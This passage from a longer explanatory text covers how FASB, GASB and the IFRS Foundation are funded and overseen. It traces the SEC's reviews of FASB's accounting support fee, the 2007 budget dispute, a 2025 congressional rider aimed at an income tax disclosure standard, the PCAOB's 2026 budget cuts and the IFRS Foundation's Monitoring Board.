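Weaker government control also carried a legal risk. In July 2003 the FAF's outside lawyer, John Bostelman, told the trustees that a lawsuit was more likely over FASB's fee than over the PCAOB's, according to PLANSPONSOR's *FASB Trustees Prepare for Legal Challenges to Fees* (2003). The SEC supervised the PCAOB directly, but a private foundation oversaw FASB, so a company could argue that federal law forced one private party to pay another without enough direct government oversight.

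### The policy statement of April 2003

The SEC had to recognise FASB under the new law before FASB could collect anything, but the conditions were circular. Section 108 allowed the SEC to recognise only a body funded through Section 109, which in turn funded only a body the SEC had recognised. The SEC addressed this in a footnote to its policy statement of April 25, 2003, explaining that it was endorsing FASB so that work on the funding could begin, and that it expected the money to follow "in the near term".

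The SEC found that FASB and the FAF met the conditions of Section 108, and that FASB was capable of improving financial reporting and investor protection. It gave only brief reasons for its finding on the FAF. The FAF had told the SEC that most trustees had no recent association with an audit firm, and the SEC relied on its "past relationship with the FAF" to conclude that the trustees served the public interest. The SEC did not discuss how many trustees came from companies that followed FASB's standards, and the Act did not require it to.

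The rest of the statement is mostly about what the SEC expected in return. Besides dealing promptly with the issues that SEC staff referred to it, FASB should:

- consider international convergence, and rely more on broad principles where that was reasonable
- finish projects faster without cutting short public consultation
- weigh the views of those affected, and the expected benefits and costs of each standard
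- make information and staff reasonably available when the SEC needed help in understanding or applying a standard

The SEC asked FASB to work faster and said it would review requests for a larger budget if too few staff or resources were slowing FASB down. When FEI complained about FASB's speed in 1996, a larger budget would have meant asking donors for more money.

The SEC wrote that FASB should be free to explore and discuss issues without constraint, so that its standards would be unbiased and credible. The SEC also judges whether FASB's conclusions serve investors, so FASB's freedom is safest when it and the SEC already agree on what investors need.

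The SEC also kept its role of being consulted before appointments, and the statement cites the 1996 settlement as a precedent. In 1996 Levitt had initially asked for the power to approve trustees. In 2003 the SEC accepted consultation instead, but extended it to FASB members. The FAF could still appoint someone the SEC disliked, but only against the advice of the agency that recognised its standards and reviewed its fee.

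The SEC's policy statement was not a formal rule, so the SEC did not have to consult the public before issuing it and can revise it the same way. FASB's recognition depends on this statement because the statute permits recognition but does not itself grant it. Huber (2015), in *The SEC's Ultra Vires Recognition of the FASB*, argued that the SEC exceeded its authority by recognizing FASB. The SEC has nevertheless continued to treat FASB's standards as generally accepted and to review its fee.

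### The first fee review and the first bills

The SEC's first review covered calendar year 2003, and the SEC finished it more than halfway through that year. It examined the proposed fee and the budgets of FASB and the FAF. It also examined how those budgets related to that of the Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), the FAF's board for state and local governments, which the new fee did not fund. FASB and GASB shared administrative staff and offices, so issuers could have ended up paying for GASB's work.

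The order states the SEC's conclusion but gives no figures and doesn't explain how the SEC tested the budget. The SEC (2004) issued its second order the following February in nearly the same words. Outsiders could learn from these orders that the SEC had no objection, but not whether it had asked for changes beforehand.

The first fee was well below the FAF's estimate of FASB's costs for 2003, but it nearly covered the $20.5 million that FASB actually spent. It was about three times what donors had given in 2001, so it also covered most of the costs that publication sales had been covering. In 2004 the fee rose by 29 percent to $25.4 million.

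The FAF moved $5.25 million out of its reserve fund in 2003 to keep operating until the first accounting support fee payments arrived. It put $6 million back late that year, once it was clear that the fee would cover FASB's needs.

In March 2003 Herz warned that some companies might refuse to pay the fee, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Companies Prepare FASB Fee Boycott* (2003). Some thought it was an unfair tax. Others, he said, didn't care about that but saw a way to "throw a monkey wrench" into FASB's renewed effort to make companies count stock options as an expense. In July Samuel DiPiazza, a FAF trustee and chief executive of the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, thought a legal challenge was highly probable. The trustees' worst case was that companies would stop paying while a lawsuit went through the courts, and FASB would use up its reserves.

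Most of the trustees did not expect that to happen, because of how the PCAOB planned to enforce payment. A bill falls due after 30 days, and interest then runs at 6 percent a year. Under the 2003 rules, the PCAOB could send a second notice after 60 days and report the issuer to the SEC after 90. An audit firm also cannot sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company has a fee past due, unless the company has formally disputed the calculation. A public company without a clean opinion would have trouble staying listed or raising money, which Johnson called "the leverage."

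Accounting firms objected to being used in this way and suggested that the PCAOB report non-payers to the SEC instead. The PCAOB replied that the SEC had limited resources and other priorities, so it might not sue over an unpaid fee. The PCAOB did make the check easy for auditors, who may accept a written statement from management that the company has paid. The current rules add a one-time exception for a company that urgently needs an audit report for a filing or a sale of securities, but the company still owes the fee.

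FASB's fee totaled $45.05 million in its first two years, and companies had paid all but $13,000 of that by the end of 2004. We can't tell from the accounts how much of this was due to the audit rule and how much to the small size of most bills. The companies that objected to FASB's work on stock options were by then paying for it, and FASB issued the stock option standard in December 2004.

GASB shows what might have happened to FASB without the fee. It had the same trustees and parent foundation but still relied on voluntary contributions and publication sales. In 2004 these brought in about $3.9 million after the direct costs of sales, while the FAF's expenses for everything other than FASB were about $5.7 million. The FAF was asking cities and counties for contributions based on their population and planned to approach investors next. Its chairman, Robert Denham, wrote that GASB lacked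 a "sufficient and stable funding base". GASB now has its own support fee.

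## 2003–2026: Pressure on the fee from the SEC and Congress

After the accounting support fee took effect, companies that disliked a FASB proposal could no longer withhold money, but they could still lobby Congress. In 2003, 111 members of the House sponsored a bill that would have required a three-year study of employee stock options before the SEC could approve a rule making companies count them as an expense. The bill did not become law, and FASB issued its standard.

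That bill left FASB's funding alone, but two later disputes involved it. In 2007 the SEC finished its review of FASB's budget only after gaining more say over appointments. In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop the SEC from reviewing the budget until FASB withdrew a standard.

### The 2007 budget delay

On December 11, 2006, the FAF told the SEC that at the start of January it would reappoint Robert Herz as FASB's chair and appoint or reappoint six of its own trustees. In its 2003 policy statement, the SEC had asked for "timely notice" of appointments without saying how much notice that meant. Accounting Today's *SEC and Levitt ruffle FASB, GASB over appointments, structure* reports that the SEC thought being given a finished list went against the spirit of that statement. The SEC doesn't seem to have objected to anyone on the list.

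The FAF submitted FASB's 2007 budget to the SEC at the end of October. The PCAOB submitted its own budget on November 30, and the SEC approved it eight days later. The SEC did not approve FASB's budget until March 14, three business days after the FAF signed a memo giving the SEC a larger role in appointments.

Frank Minter, the FAF's vice president, said a member of the SEC's staff told the FAF that it had to make the changes before the SEC would approve the budget. The SEC had first sent a nine-page document, which the two sides reduced to a two-page memo. The FAF agreed to give at least 30 days' notice, and preferably 45, of candidates for seats on FASB and its own board. SEC commissioners could suggest other candidates and interview the finalists. The FAF still made the final choice, but Minter said the SEC refused to let it assume that members who had done well could stay on without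 another review.

The SEC also turned down a pay raise for FASB's members. The FAF's president, Robert DeSantis, said it was the only item the SEC rejected after asking 40 to 50 questions about the budget. He did not consider it a dispute. He thought the SEC accepted that pay should catch up with the market, but not in 2007. A year later the SEC accepted a budget that raised board members' pay by 8.5 percent.

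The SEC's spokesman, John Nester, denied that the memo gave the agency any new power. His reported comments did not address Minter's account of how the SEC had obtained it. McIntyre (2007) reports in *A Camel's Nose Under A Tent* that the FAF's chairman, Robert Denham, did not think the agreement fundamentally changed FASB's ability to be independent. Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, called the affair "much ado about nothing". He recalled that in late 2001, before the fee existed, he had refused to accept the FAF's choice of FASB chair because the FAF had told him about it only at the last minute.

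People at FASB were more worried. Edward Trott, a board member about to retire, said the SEC had suggested candidates before but had never tried to formalise a power to nominate or interview them. He and a former chair, Edmund Jenkins, feared that Congress would use the new process to influence FASB through the SEC. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman at the time, had pointed out as a congressman in 1996 that no law let the SEC approve the FAF's trustees, and had sponsored the stock options bill in 2003.

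The delay probably cost FASB little money. The SEC finished its 2004 review in February and its 2026 review in March, so mid-March was not unusually late. The FAF also had savings. But the trustees could not know how long the SEC would wait, and they gave the SEC a new formal role in appointments.

### Does "review" allow this?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes FASB's fee only "subject to review", so McIntyre asked where the SEC had found the authority to do more. In a comment in *SEC Used Budget to Strong-Arm FASB?* (2007), a post on a securities law site, a reader argued in more detail that the Act recognised the FAF's role in approving FASB's budget, and that Congress had meant to preserve FASB's existing independence from the SEC. If so, the SEC had no right to refuse raises that the FAF had already approved.

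Nester answered that the Act requires the SEC to certify that the standard setter can do its job, which means looking at its budget and governance. This argument has some merit, since the SEC can stop recognising FASB if the FAF no longer meets the legal conditions, and some of those conditions concern trustees. But those conditions are in Section 108, which covers recognition. Under Section 109, the SEC only has to decide whether the fee is consistent with that section, and how much notice the FAF gives before an appointment has no obvious bearing on that.

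The SEC's formal decision, *Order Regarding Review of FASB Accounting Support Fee for 2007* (2007), doesn't settle the matter. It calls the SEC's work a review and finds the fee consistent with Section 109, but it does not mention appointments or pay, so readers could not have learned from it that the SEC had asked for anything in return. The FAF signed the memo instead of testing the legal argument.

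In practice, the SEC has power over the fee because FASB does not bill issuers until the SEC has issued its order, and Section 109 sets no deadline for the review. The PCAOB has better protection against delay, although the SEC controls it more closely. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a rule that sets a timetable for the SEC's decisions as well as the PCAOB's submissions.

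### Who chooses the trustees, and whether it matters

While the SEC was seeking more influence over the FAF, former SEC chairman Arthur Levitt thought that interest groups still had too much. In a 2007 newspaper essay, he wrote that FASB and GASB, the FAF's board for state and local governments, had "fallen captive to constituent groups". He wanted trustees chosen for their integrity and knowledge rather than to represent a sector. Denham cited FASB's stock option standard as evidence that the board could resist such groups.

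Soon afterwards, the FAF did change how it chose trustees. Its *Request for Comments on Proposed Changes to Oversight, Structure, and Operations*, from December 2007, shows how much of the old system had survived. Six financial organisations nominated eight of the 16 trustees, and three of those eight came from the AICPA. The FAF could reject these nominees, but not the three trustees elected by organisations of government finance officials. The trustees themselves chose the other five.

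Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights* (2008) lists the changes that the trustees then adopted. They invited many more organisations to nominate candidates and replaced a three-year term, renewable once, with a single five-year term. They had proposed the single term partly because they thought boards like theirs tended to reappoint people almost automatically. They also gave themselves the final decision on every seat. The Financial Accounting Foundation later wrote that this effectively ended direct appointments by outside groups.

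The trustees also cut FASB from seven members to five (it has since returned to seven) and let its chair set the agenda, which had previously required a majority vote. That made the choice of chair more important, just after the SEC had gained the right to interview candidates. Nothing suggests that the SEC asked for this, and Denham said the trustees had acted "very much with an eye to convergence" with international standards.

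These disputes over seats matter only if different people would write different standards. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) tested this on 149 draft standards that FASB proposed between 1973 and 2007. They collected data on the 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in those years, including their time in office, political party, and any earlier career in auditing or financial services.

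Allen and Ramanna compared the drafts on two qualities that FASB considered fundamental, relevance (how useful a figure is for making decisions) and reliability (how far readers can depend on it). They based each draft's scores on what the largest audit firms had written about it at the time, drawing on 908 comment letters in all. Audit firms have their own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits, so two research assistants who did not know the study's purpose also assessed the drafts. Allen and Ramanna then looked for a statistical relationship between the scores and the average background of the people in office.

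The clearest result was that when more FASB members came from investment banking or investment management, the board tended to propose standards that auditors considered more relevant but less reliable. Part of the reason was that these members tended to favour fair value, the method that later put Strategy's unsold bitcoin gains into its profits. A career in auditing made no measurable difference. Boards with more Democrats showed the opposite pattern, but this disappeared once Allen and Ramanna accounted for careers in finance. Dropping any one person from the data did not change the main results.

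This association has more than one possible explanation. Members from finance may have brought their own views with them. But the financial industry was also growing, and its influence may have led to both more finance people on the board and more fair value standards. Allen and Ramanna could not rule this out. In *How does the FASB make decisions?*, Jiang, Wang and Wangerin (2018) studied the opinions members wrote when voting against a standard, and found that professional background did not fully explain members' positions on fair value.

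The study also can't show whether the fee changed anything, because FASB depended on donations for 30 of the 35 years it covers. With secure funding, donors can't threaten to stop paying, but someone still has to choose the board's members, and who they choose seems to affect what the board proposes.

### A spending bill aimed at a tax standard

In December 2023 FASB issued a standard that requires companies to disclose more about the income taxes they pay. Each year a company must split the total into federal, state and foreign taxes, and name any jurisdiction that received at least 5 percent of it. Investors supported the standard and business groups disliked it. Earlier that year, Republican members of the House had urged FASB to drop the plan. According to Accounting Today's *House Republicans propose to withhold funds from FASB*, they argued that foreign governments would use the figures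 to audit American companies, and that foreign competitors, many of which follow IFRS and would not have to publish the same details, could learn about their tax strategies.

FASB went ahead, and large companies were due to first apply the standard in their 2025 accounts. In July 2025, House Republicans released a spending bill with a rider, a condition attached to the money. The rider barred the use of any funds in the bill "to review or approve the budget" of FASB until FASB withdrew the standard.

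*House Report 119-236* gives the House Appropriations Committee's reasons. The committee considered the standard harmful to investors and inconsistent with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and complained that FASB had not done an independent and thorough cost-benefit analysis. It "directs" FASB to withdraw the standard and start again, although a committee report is not law and FASB is not a government agency. The legal complaint is also weak, because Section 108 does not list a cost-benefit analysis among its conditions for recognition. The SEC said in its 2003 policy statement that it expects FASB to weigh costs and benefits, but any failure to do so would be for the SEC to raise.

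The committee approved the bill by 35 votes to 28 on September 3, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Panel Advances Bill to Cut IRS Enforcement Funding* (2025). It then went onto the House calendar, and FastDemocracy's *HR 5166* (2025) records no vote by the full House. Flook and Leddy's *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that negotiators removed the rider from the final House-Senate compromise.

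FASB did not withdraw the standard. When asked in November 2025 whether FASB might do so under serious pressure, its chair, Richard Jones, told reporters he could not speculate, but said the standard was in effect and companies would apply it in their year-end accounts. CFO Dive noted that he did not explicitly rule out a withdrawal. FASB's spokesperson said the board had not recently received a formal request from lawmakers to withdraw the standard.

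House appropriators left the rider out of their fiscal 2027 bill, which the committee approved by 34 votes to 28 in April 2026. But according to Flook and Leddy's *House Panel Advances Bill Slashing IRS Enforcement Budget, SEC Funds*, they repeated the criticism in the accompanying report and told the SEC to brief the committee on the standard's effects and recommend ways to reduce its burden on companies. By then companies had begun reporting under the standard, which probably made withdrawing it less attractive to them.

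### How Congress could reach a fee it does not appropriate

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, FASB's fee is not public money and needs no appropriation. The rider was consistent with both points because it was aimed at the SEC. The SEC's budget comes from charges on securities trades, but Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend, and it can attach conditions.

The rider would have barred SEC staff from spending paid time on reviewing FASB's budget during the fiscal year ending in September 2026, which includes the months when the SEC usually reviews the fee. Without a review, the SEC could not have issued the order that normally comes before the bills. If FASB had sent bills anyway, companies could have argued that they did not owe a fee the SEC had not reviewed. FASB might have replied that a fee "subject to review" is still valid when Congress prevents the review, but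 no court has had to decide that.

FASB would then have had to rely on its publishing revenue, its investments and the FAF's reserves. It could have operated that way for a while, but the trustees would have had to weigh one disclosure standard against funding for all their other work. Congress could instead have passed a law requiring FASB to change the income tax disclosure standard, but a rider in a large spending bill is easier to pass because members with no view on tax disclosure may vote for the bill to keep agencies open.

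Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the proposal "Congress meddling where it has zero expertise". Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that it was unprecedented. That is fair if he meant the use of FASB's funding, but members of Congress had tried to stop individual standards before, most notably on stock options.

The automatic federal spending cuts mostly delay the PCAOB's spending. For 2026 the PCAOB must hold back 5.7 percent of its budget, or $20.6 million, but it can also spend the $22.8 million it held back in 2025.

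### The PCAOB's cuts and FASB's budget

The SEC's treatment of the PCAOB in January 2026 shows how much more control the SEC has when it approves a budget than when it only reviews one. The table compares the PCAOB's cuts with FASB's budget for the same year.

| | PCAOB | FASB |
|---|---|---|
| SEC's power over the fee | Approval | Review |
| 2026 budget | $362.1 million | $55.3 million |
| Change from 2025 | Down 9.4% | Down about 1% |
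| 2026 support fee | $306.0 million | About $29.2 million |
| Change from 2025 | Down 18.4% | Down 11% |
| Pay | Chair's cut by 52%, other members' by 42% | Average raise of 3% for board and staff |

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, gave his reasons in his *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026). He wrote that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies and brokers, so the SEC had to ensure that the PCAOB spent it responsibly and did not place excessive burdens on businesses. He wanted board pay to be closer to what people expect in public service, and had already voted against the PCAOB's budget over salaries as a commissioner in 2007. Thomson Reuters puts the new pay at about $323,000 for the chair and $317,000 for each other board member, which implies that the chair previously earned about $673,000. Atkins also wanted a new strategic plan that would bring the PCAOB "back to basics".

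Critics think the SEC wants a weaker regulator. Castonguay told CFO Dive that the cuts could reduce the number of audits the PCAOB inspects and make it harder to match private-sector wages. He thought the SEC wanted FASB to do more with less, but wanted the PCAOB to "do less with less". Other observers expected the smaller budget to constrain enforcement. They may be right, but the budget approved in January is not enough to tell. The chair's $323,000 salary is also still high by government standards.

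The PCAOB formally made these cuts itself. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the board's members voted for them unanimously in December, soon after the board survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. But it would have been hard for the members to vote for anything very different. The SEC had already responded to the preliminary budget, and it appoints the members and, since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, can remove them at will.

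FASB's smaller fee doesn't mean a similar cut in its work. The FAF builds its budget "bottom-up" from planned projects and goals, according to its budget report. For 2026 it removed three permanent technical staff, added two fellows and reduced paid time off. A spokesperson called the budget appropriate to support FASB's operations, and Castonguay expected little effect on its standards. Francine McKenna, who teaches at Montclair State University, agreed, but expected FASB to move quickly on favoured subjects such as crypto and never put others on its agenda.

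The fee fell from $42.9 million in 2024 to $32.8 million in 2025, and the 2026 fee is almost a third lower than the 2024 fee. It covers slightly more than half of FASB's budget for 2026. The remaining $26 million or so has to come from other income, such as publishing and investments, or from the FAF's savings. The FAF also drew on its savings in 2008, when it charged issuers $23.7 million towards a budget of $31.1 million and met the rest from cash reserves and investment income.

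Reserves give FASB some protection if a review is late or a rider passes, but less if they are used to keep the fee low. The $39.8 million that the FAF had in reserve at the end of 2004 would cover less than nine months of FASB's 2026 budget.

### A fee for government accounting

GASB went without a compulsory fee for longer than FASB did. In 2006 it needed $6 million, of which $2.1 million came from contributions by state and local governments, $2.2 million from sales of publications, and $1.7 million from the FAF's reserves. In 2007 the FAF's trustees suggested that state governments might impose a charge, but did not know how best to arrange one.

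Congress chose different payers for GASB in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act lets the SEC require FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American brokers, to collect a fee for GASB from its member firms. Each firm's share depends on how much it trades in municipal bonds, which state and local governments issue to borrow money. The Act gives the SEC no oversight of GASB's budget or technical agenda through this fee, a protection FASB does not have. In 2026 the fee fell by 9 percent.

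This separates the people who pay from the people who follow the standards. A city that dislikes a GASB standard can't threaten to withhold the fee, because it doesn't pay it, and brokers have little reason to care whether a city's pension debts look large or small. But brokers do have reason to ask why they are paying. *Why critics say 'unfair' GASB fee warrants revisiting* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Truth in Accounting, a group that analyses government finances, wrote to the SEC with "strong concerns" about the fee and GASB's broader role. The obvious case for calling the fee unfair is that brokers pay it, while governments prepare the accounts and taxpayers and bondholders use them. Brokers still benefit indirectly, because better accounts make it easier to price and sell the bonds they trade.

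### Which kind of independence the fee secured

The fee has made FASB's income largely independent of the companies that follow its standards. The tax standard is good evidence of this, because business groups opposed it and companies still had to pay for the board that wrote it. But the fee did not keep company executives off FASB or the FAF's board, and companies can still complain to people who have power over the fee.

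FASB did not gain the same independence from the SEC. The SEC reviews FASB's budget every year, and prolonging that review is much easier than withdrawing recognition.

Congress gave up the power to set FASB's budget but still controls the SEC, which must review that budget. The rider failed because negotiators dropped it from the final bill, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would not prevent a later Congress from passing the same provision.

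## 2001–2020: The IFRS Foundation's trustees, donors and Monitoring Board

The IASB took on its present form in 2001, a year before Congress began funding FASB through a compulsory fee. No legislature has authority over companies worldwide, so none could impose such a fee for the IASB. The IFRS Foundation, called the IASC Foundation until 2010, has therefore always had to ask for contributions. It relied on accounting firms and companies at first, and later tried to get each country to arrange a regular payment.

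### From a committee of volunteers to the IASB

The IASB's predecessor was the International Accounting Standards Committee, founded in 1973. *Creation of World Wide Accounting Standards* (Ruder, Canfield and Hollister, 2005) describes how it worked in its last years. By 1999 its members were 133 professional accounting bodies from 103 countries. Thirteen countries and three outside organisations held the seats on its board. Their delegates were volunteers who kept their ordinary jobs. As many as 70 people had the right to speak at a meeting, and the public could not attend.

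In 1995 the committee and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global association of securities regulators, agreed to produce a core set of standards that companies could use to sell shares in several countries. The SEC had no authority over the committee, but the plan needed its support because it controlled access to the world's largest financial market. Foreign companies selling shares in the United States had to reconcile their accounts to GAAP, showing what their results would have been under American rules, and only the SEC could drop that requirement. In 1996 the SEC announced that the committee's standards would have to be comprehensive, of high quality, and rigorously interpreted and applied.

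A working party proposed a new structure in December 1998. A group of 11 would draft standards, and a board of 25 would have the final vote on them. National accountancy bodies would hold 20 of the board's seats. The European Commission favoured a large voting board with members from many countries, because it thought broad approval made standards legitimate. The SEC, FASB and the AICPA wanted a small board of independent experts to make the final decision, partly because part-time boards drawn from the profession had already failed in the United States.

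The compromise of November 1999 gave the Americans the board they wanted. Geography would count in choosing the trustees rather than the board, with six trustees from North America, six from Europe, four from the Asia-Pacific region and three from anywhere. Turner (1999), in *Statement of SEC Chief Accountant Lynn E. Turner on IASC Board Decision*, welcomed the plan but said its final acceptance would depend on getting good trustees and board members.

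The SEC also helped select the foundation's first 19 trustees. Levitt, its chairman, who had fought companies over the FAF's trustees in 1996, chaired the selection committee, according to the SEC (2001). The trustees included Volcker as chair, executives of Pfizer and Mitsui, and Ruder, a former SEC chairman who argues strongly for the IASB's independence in his article. Three more came from Ernst & Young, Deloitte and PricewaterhouseCoopers, which were among the foundation's main donors.

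The trustees appointed 14 board members, 12 of them full-time. At least three had to have a background in auditing, three in preparing company accounts and three in using them, and one had to be an academic. Eight votes were enough to issue a standard.

### Raising money without the power to charge

The five largest audit firms gave $1 million each when the IASB started, according to a book in O'Reilly's online library. Companies gave up to $50,000, and regulators and banks also contributed. Relying on donations had the same weakness as it did at FASB, which Enron's question about special access had shown. It also left most of the cost to a few voluntary donors. In 2006 fewer than 200 companies and organisations contributed, although about 7,000 companies in the European Union alone used the standards.

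Some smaller listed companies did not think they owed the IASB anything. In Accountancy Age's *Small companies to deny IASB funding*, the head of a group representing them predicted that they would be "outraged" if asked to pay. They had not asked for the new standards, which made their accounts more expensive to prepare.

In June 2006 the trustees agreed on four principles for a better funding system. It should raise money from all the main participants in capital markets, and put enough pressure on them to make it very difficult to use the standards without paying. Contributors should not attach conditions that would infringe on the board's independence. Each major economy should pay a share based on its GDP.

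The trustees acknowledged in the IASC Foundation's *Securing a stable and independent basis of funding* (2009) that the foundation had "no authority to impose a funding system". They could only ask countries to cooperate, and each country chose its own method. Britain and Italy used levies on companies, the Dutch finance ministry paid, and Luxembourg paid through its stock exchange. In Germany more than 100 companies made voluntary contributions of up to €36,000 each. In the United States 33 companies gave between $3,750 and $200,000 each. A levy on all listed companies works much like FASB's fee, but the German and American systems still relied on fundraising.

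The table compares the contributions the IFRS Foundation expected in 2009 with those listed in its *Annual Report 2020*. It leaves out income from publications.

| Source | 2009 (expected) | Share | 2020 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International accounting firms | £5.7 million | 32% | £2.3 million | 13% |
| European Commission | None | 0% | £4.3 million | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands and Spain | £3.8 million | 21% | £2.6 million | 14% |
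| Japan | £1.9 million | 11% | £2.4 million | 13% |
| China, excluding Hong Kong | £0.6 million | 3% | £2.1 million | 12% |
| United States | £2.4 million | 13% | £0.4 million | 2% |
| All others | £3.4 million | 19% | £4.2 million | 23% |
| Total | £17.8 million | | £18.5 million | |

The foundation became much less dependent on accounting firms, but only slowly. Each of the four largest firms was due to give $2 million in 2009, twice what it had given at the start. Williams (2018) reports that in 2017 accounting firms supplied 27 percent of the foundation's income, public authorities 52 percent and publishing 21 percent. Excluding publishing income, the firms' share was about a third, much the same as in 2009. By 2020 the four largest firms were giving only $550,000 each.

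Meanwhile, the foundation came to depend more on European funding. The European Commission and the five European countries in the table supplied 37 percent of contributions in 2020, a larger share than the accounting firms gave in 2009. Germany's contribution fell by more than half over the same period, so some of the Commission's money may have replaced national payments.

### The missing American share

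American donations fell the most. Two donors, the investment banks Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The chairman of the trustees, Gerrit Zalm, said their collapse had added to a shortfall in American funding, according to Accountancy Age's *Lehman collapse contributed to IASB funding issues* (2010). The foundation had to draw on its reserves. By 2020 only six American donors remained, including Oracle, Bank of America and the AICPA.

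The IFRS Foundation (2012) calculated that a US contribution based on GDP would have been just over £4 million in 2012, but it expected to collect only £1.3 million. Americans held 20 to 25 percent of the seats on the Foundation's bodies. The trustees had been discussing a public funding arrangement with the SEC since 2009 without finding one. According to FM magazine's *IFRS Foundation report says US SEC’s concerns can be overcome*, this was difficult because the SEC cannot raise funds for a private organisation and a payment to the IASB could look like a foreign subsidy.

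At the same time, SEC staff told an accounting conference that their most significant concern about the foundation's funding was that it still relied on voluntary contributions from the large accounting firms (SEC, 2012). The concern was reasonable, but the foundation replied that a public funding arrangement in the United States would have reduced that reliance.

In *The financing of the IASB*, Larson and Kenny (2011) examined whether donors might be able to exert undue influence, looking at the donors' characteristics and their diversity by country and interest group. Diversity matters because a board with many donors can more easily withstand losing one, but it helps less when several large donors want the same thing. Audit firms, for example, may all prefer wording that reduces their risk of being sued. The mix of donors also can't show whether a donation ever changed a standard.

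### The SEC drops reconciliation

In 2007 the SEC voted unanimously to let foreign companies file accounts under IFRS without reconciling them to GAAP. The rule applied only to accounts that followed the standards exactly as the IASB had issued them, so a company using a national variation still had to reconcile. American companies had to keep using GAAP.

Funding was part of the SEC's reasoning. In *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), the SEC called the IASB's sustainability, governance and ability to operate on its own "significant considerations" in its decision. Several of the about 125 people and organisations that commented on the proposal worried that voluntary contributions could affect the quality and timeliness of standards, or at least make the IASB look less independent. A few pointed out that similar concerns had led Congress to create FASB's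 fee.

The foundation did not yet have stable funding. The SEC wrote that the trustees "continue to make progress" towards it, and was encouraged that Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had replaced voluntary contributions with levies or national payments. It thought supporting such efforts would do more good than keeping the reconciliation requirement. That may have been right, but dropping the requirement removed a strong incentive for the foundation to finish its reforms. In 2025 the SEC warned that it might reconsider that decision, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*.

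The SEC also wanted the foundation to be more accountable to public authorities, and in November 2007 it joined the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency and IOSCO in proposing a new body to oversee the trustees. Before they could set it up, the financial crisis gave European governments a reason to put pressure on the IASB.

### The crisis of October 2008

Under the IASB's rules, banks had to report some of their investments at market prices, which were falling fast. *Keeping the Promise of Global Accounting Standards* (Véron, 2011) describes how European policymakers forced the IASB to hastily change its standard on financial instruments in October 2008. The change let financial firms reclassify assets retroactively so that they no longer had to report them at market prices. The press widely reported that the IASB's chair, David Tweedie, had come close to resigning.

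The European Commission could put pressure on the IASB even though it was not yet contributing to the foundation, because European law decides which standards European companies must follow. Losing Europe would have been far worse for the IASB than losing a donor. FASB also loosened a standard after political pressure, in April 2009, even though companies had to pay its fee.

### What the Monitoring Board can and cannot do

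The Monitoring Board was formed in early 2009. Its first members were the SEC, the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency and IOSCO, which had two seats. In 2012, after a review of the foundation's governance, the board decided to admit more authorities. China's finance ministry and regulators from Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom have since joined. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, attends as a non-voting observer.

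Only capital market authorities, or international groups of them, have voting seats on the Monitoring Board, so accounting firms, companies and investors have no vote. The SEC has kept its seat although American companies do not use IFRS.

A memorandum between the Monitoring Board and the trustees sets out what each can do. The table follows the current version, the IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board's *Memorandum of Understanding to Strengthen the Institutional Framework* (2023), which also covers the ISSB.

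| Subject | The Monitoring Board's part | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees and their chair | May suggest trustees; must approve every trustee and the chair | Trustees, with the Monitoring Board's approval |
| Chairs of the IASB and ISSB | Agrees the selection criteria, assesses a shortlist and may comment on the final candidate | Trustees |
| Other members of the IASB and ISSB | None | Trustees |
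| Budget and sources of funding | Reviews them and discusses them with the trustees | Trustees |
| Agenda | May refer an issue and, if the IASB or ISSB declines it, receives an explanation | IASB or ISSB |
| Content of standards | May not influence the decision-making process or challenge decisions | IASB or ISSB |

The Monitoring Board's strongest power is to approve trustees. The IFRS Foundation's trustees gave this power to the board, a group of governments and regulators, in 2009, 13 years after the FAF refused to give the SEC the same power. Because the board has several members, no single agency controls the choice.

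The Monitoring Board sees trustee candidates late in the process. The IFRS Foundation says that candidates first disclose their interests, and an outside firm checks their backgrounds. A nominating committee and then all the trustees must agree before the names go to the Monitoring Board. The Board can reject a candidate, but the trustees choose whom to propose next.

The Monitoring Board has less power over the IFRS Foundation's money than the SEC has over FASB's. The foundation doesn't need the board's approval to spend or collect money, so the board could not delay a budget to win a concession, as the SEC did in 2007. The board also cannot make a country pay. The preamble to the 2023 memorandum still lists "a non-voluntary, transparent and stable funding platform" as something the board's members want to support.

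The arrangement also has a weak legal basis. Either side can end the memorandum with 60 days' written notice. The trustees would probably hesitate to do so, because the Monitoring Board's members decide whether companies in large markets may use the foundation's standards.

The Monitoring Board has influenced the foundation's structure through its reviews. Until its governance review, one person was both chair of the IASB and chief executive of the foundation. The board's *Review of the IFRS Foundation Governance Report* recommended separating the two jobs, and separating the staff who work on standards from those who help oversee the IASB. Otherwise the IASB's chair would also have managed the staff who helped the trustees supervise the IASB.

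### Europe attaches conditions to its money

In 2009 the European Commission proposed to give the foundation €5 million a year from 2011 to 2013, and by 2012 the Commission was its largest contributor. This was public money, so it did not come from companies with an interest in a particular standard, but European politicians soon used it to make demands.

In September 2016 the European Parliament's economic affairs committee demanded that the IASB's chair, Hans Hoogervorst, take a pay cut because it thought his salary did not fit the organisation's public interest role. A year later, Williams reports, the Parliament wanted the IASB to include prudence (roughly, the idea that accounts should err on the side of caution) in its basic principles, and linked this to future funding. The IASB called the Parliament's stance a "highly worrisome" threat to its independence.

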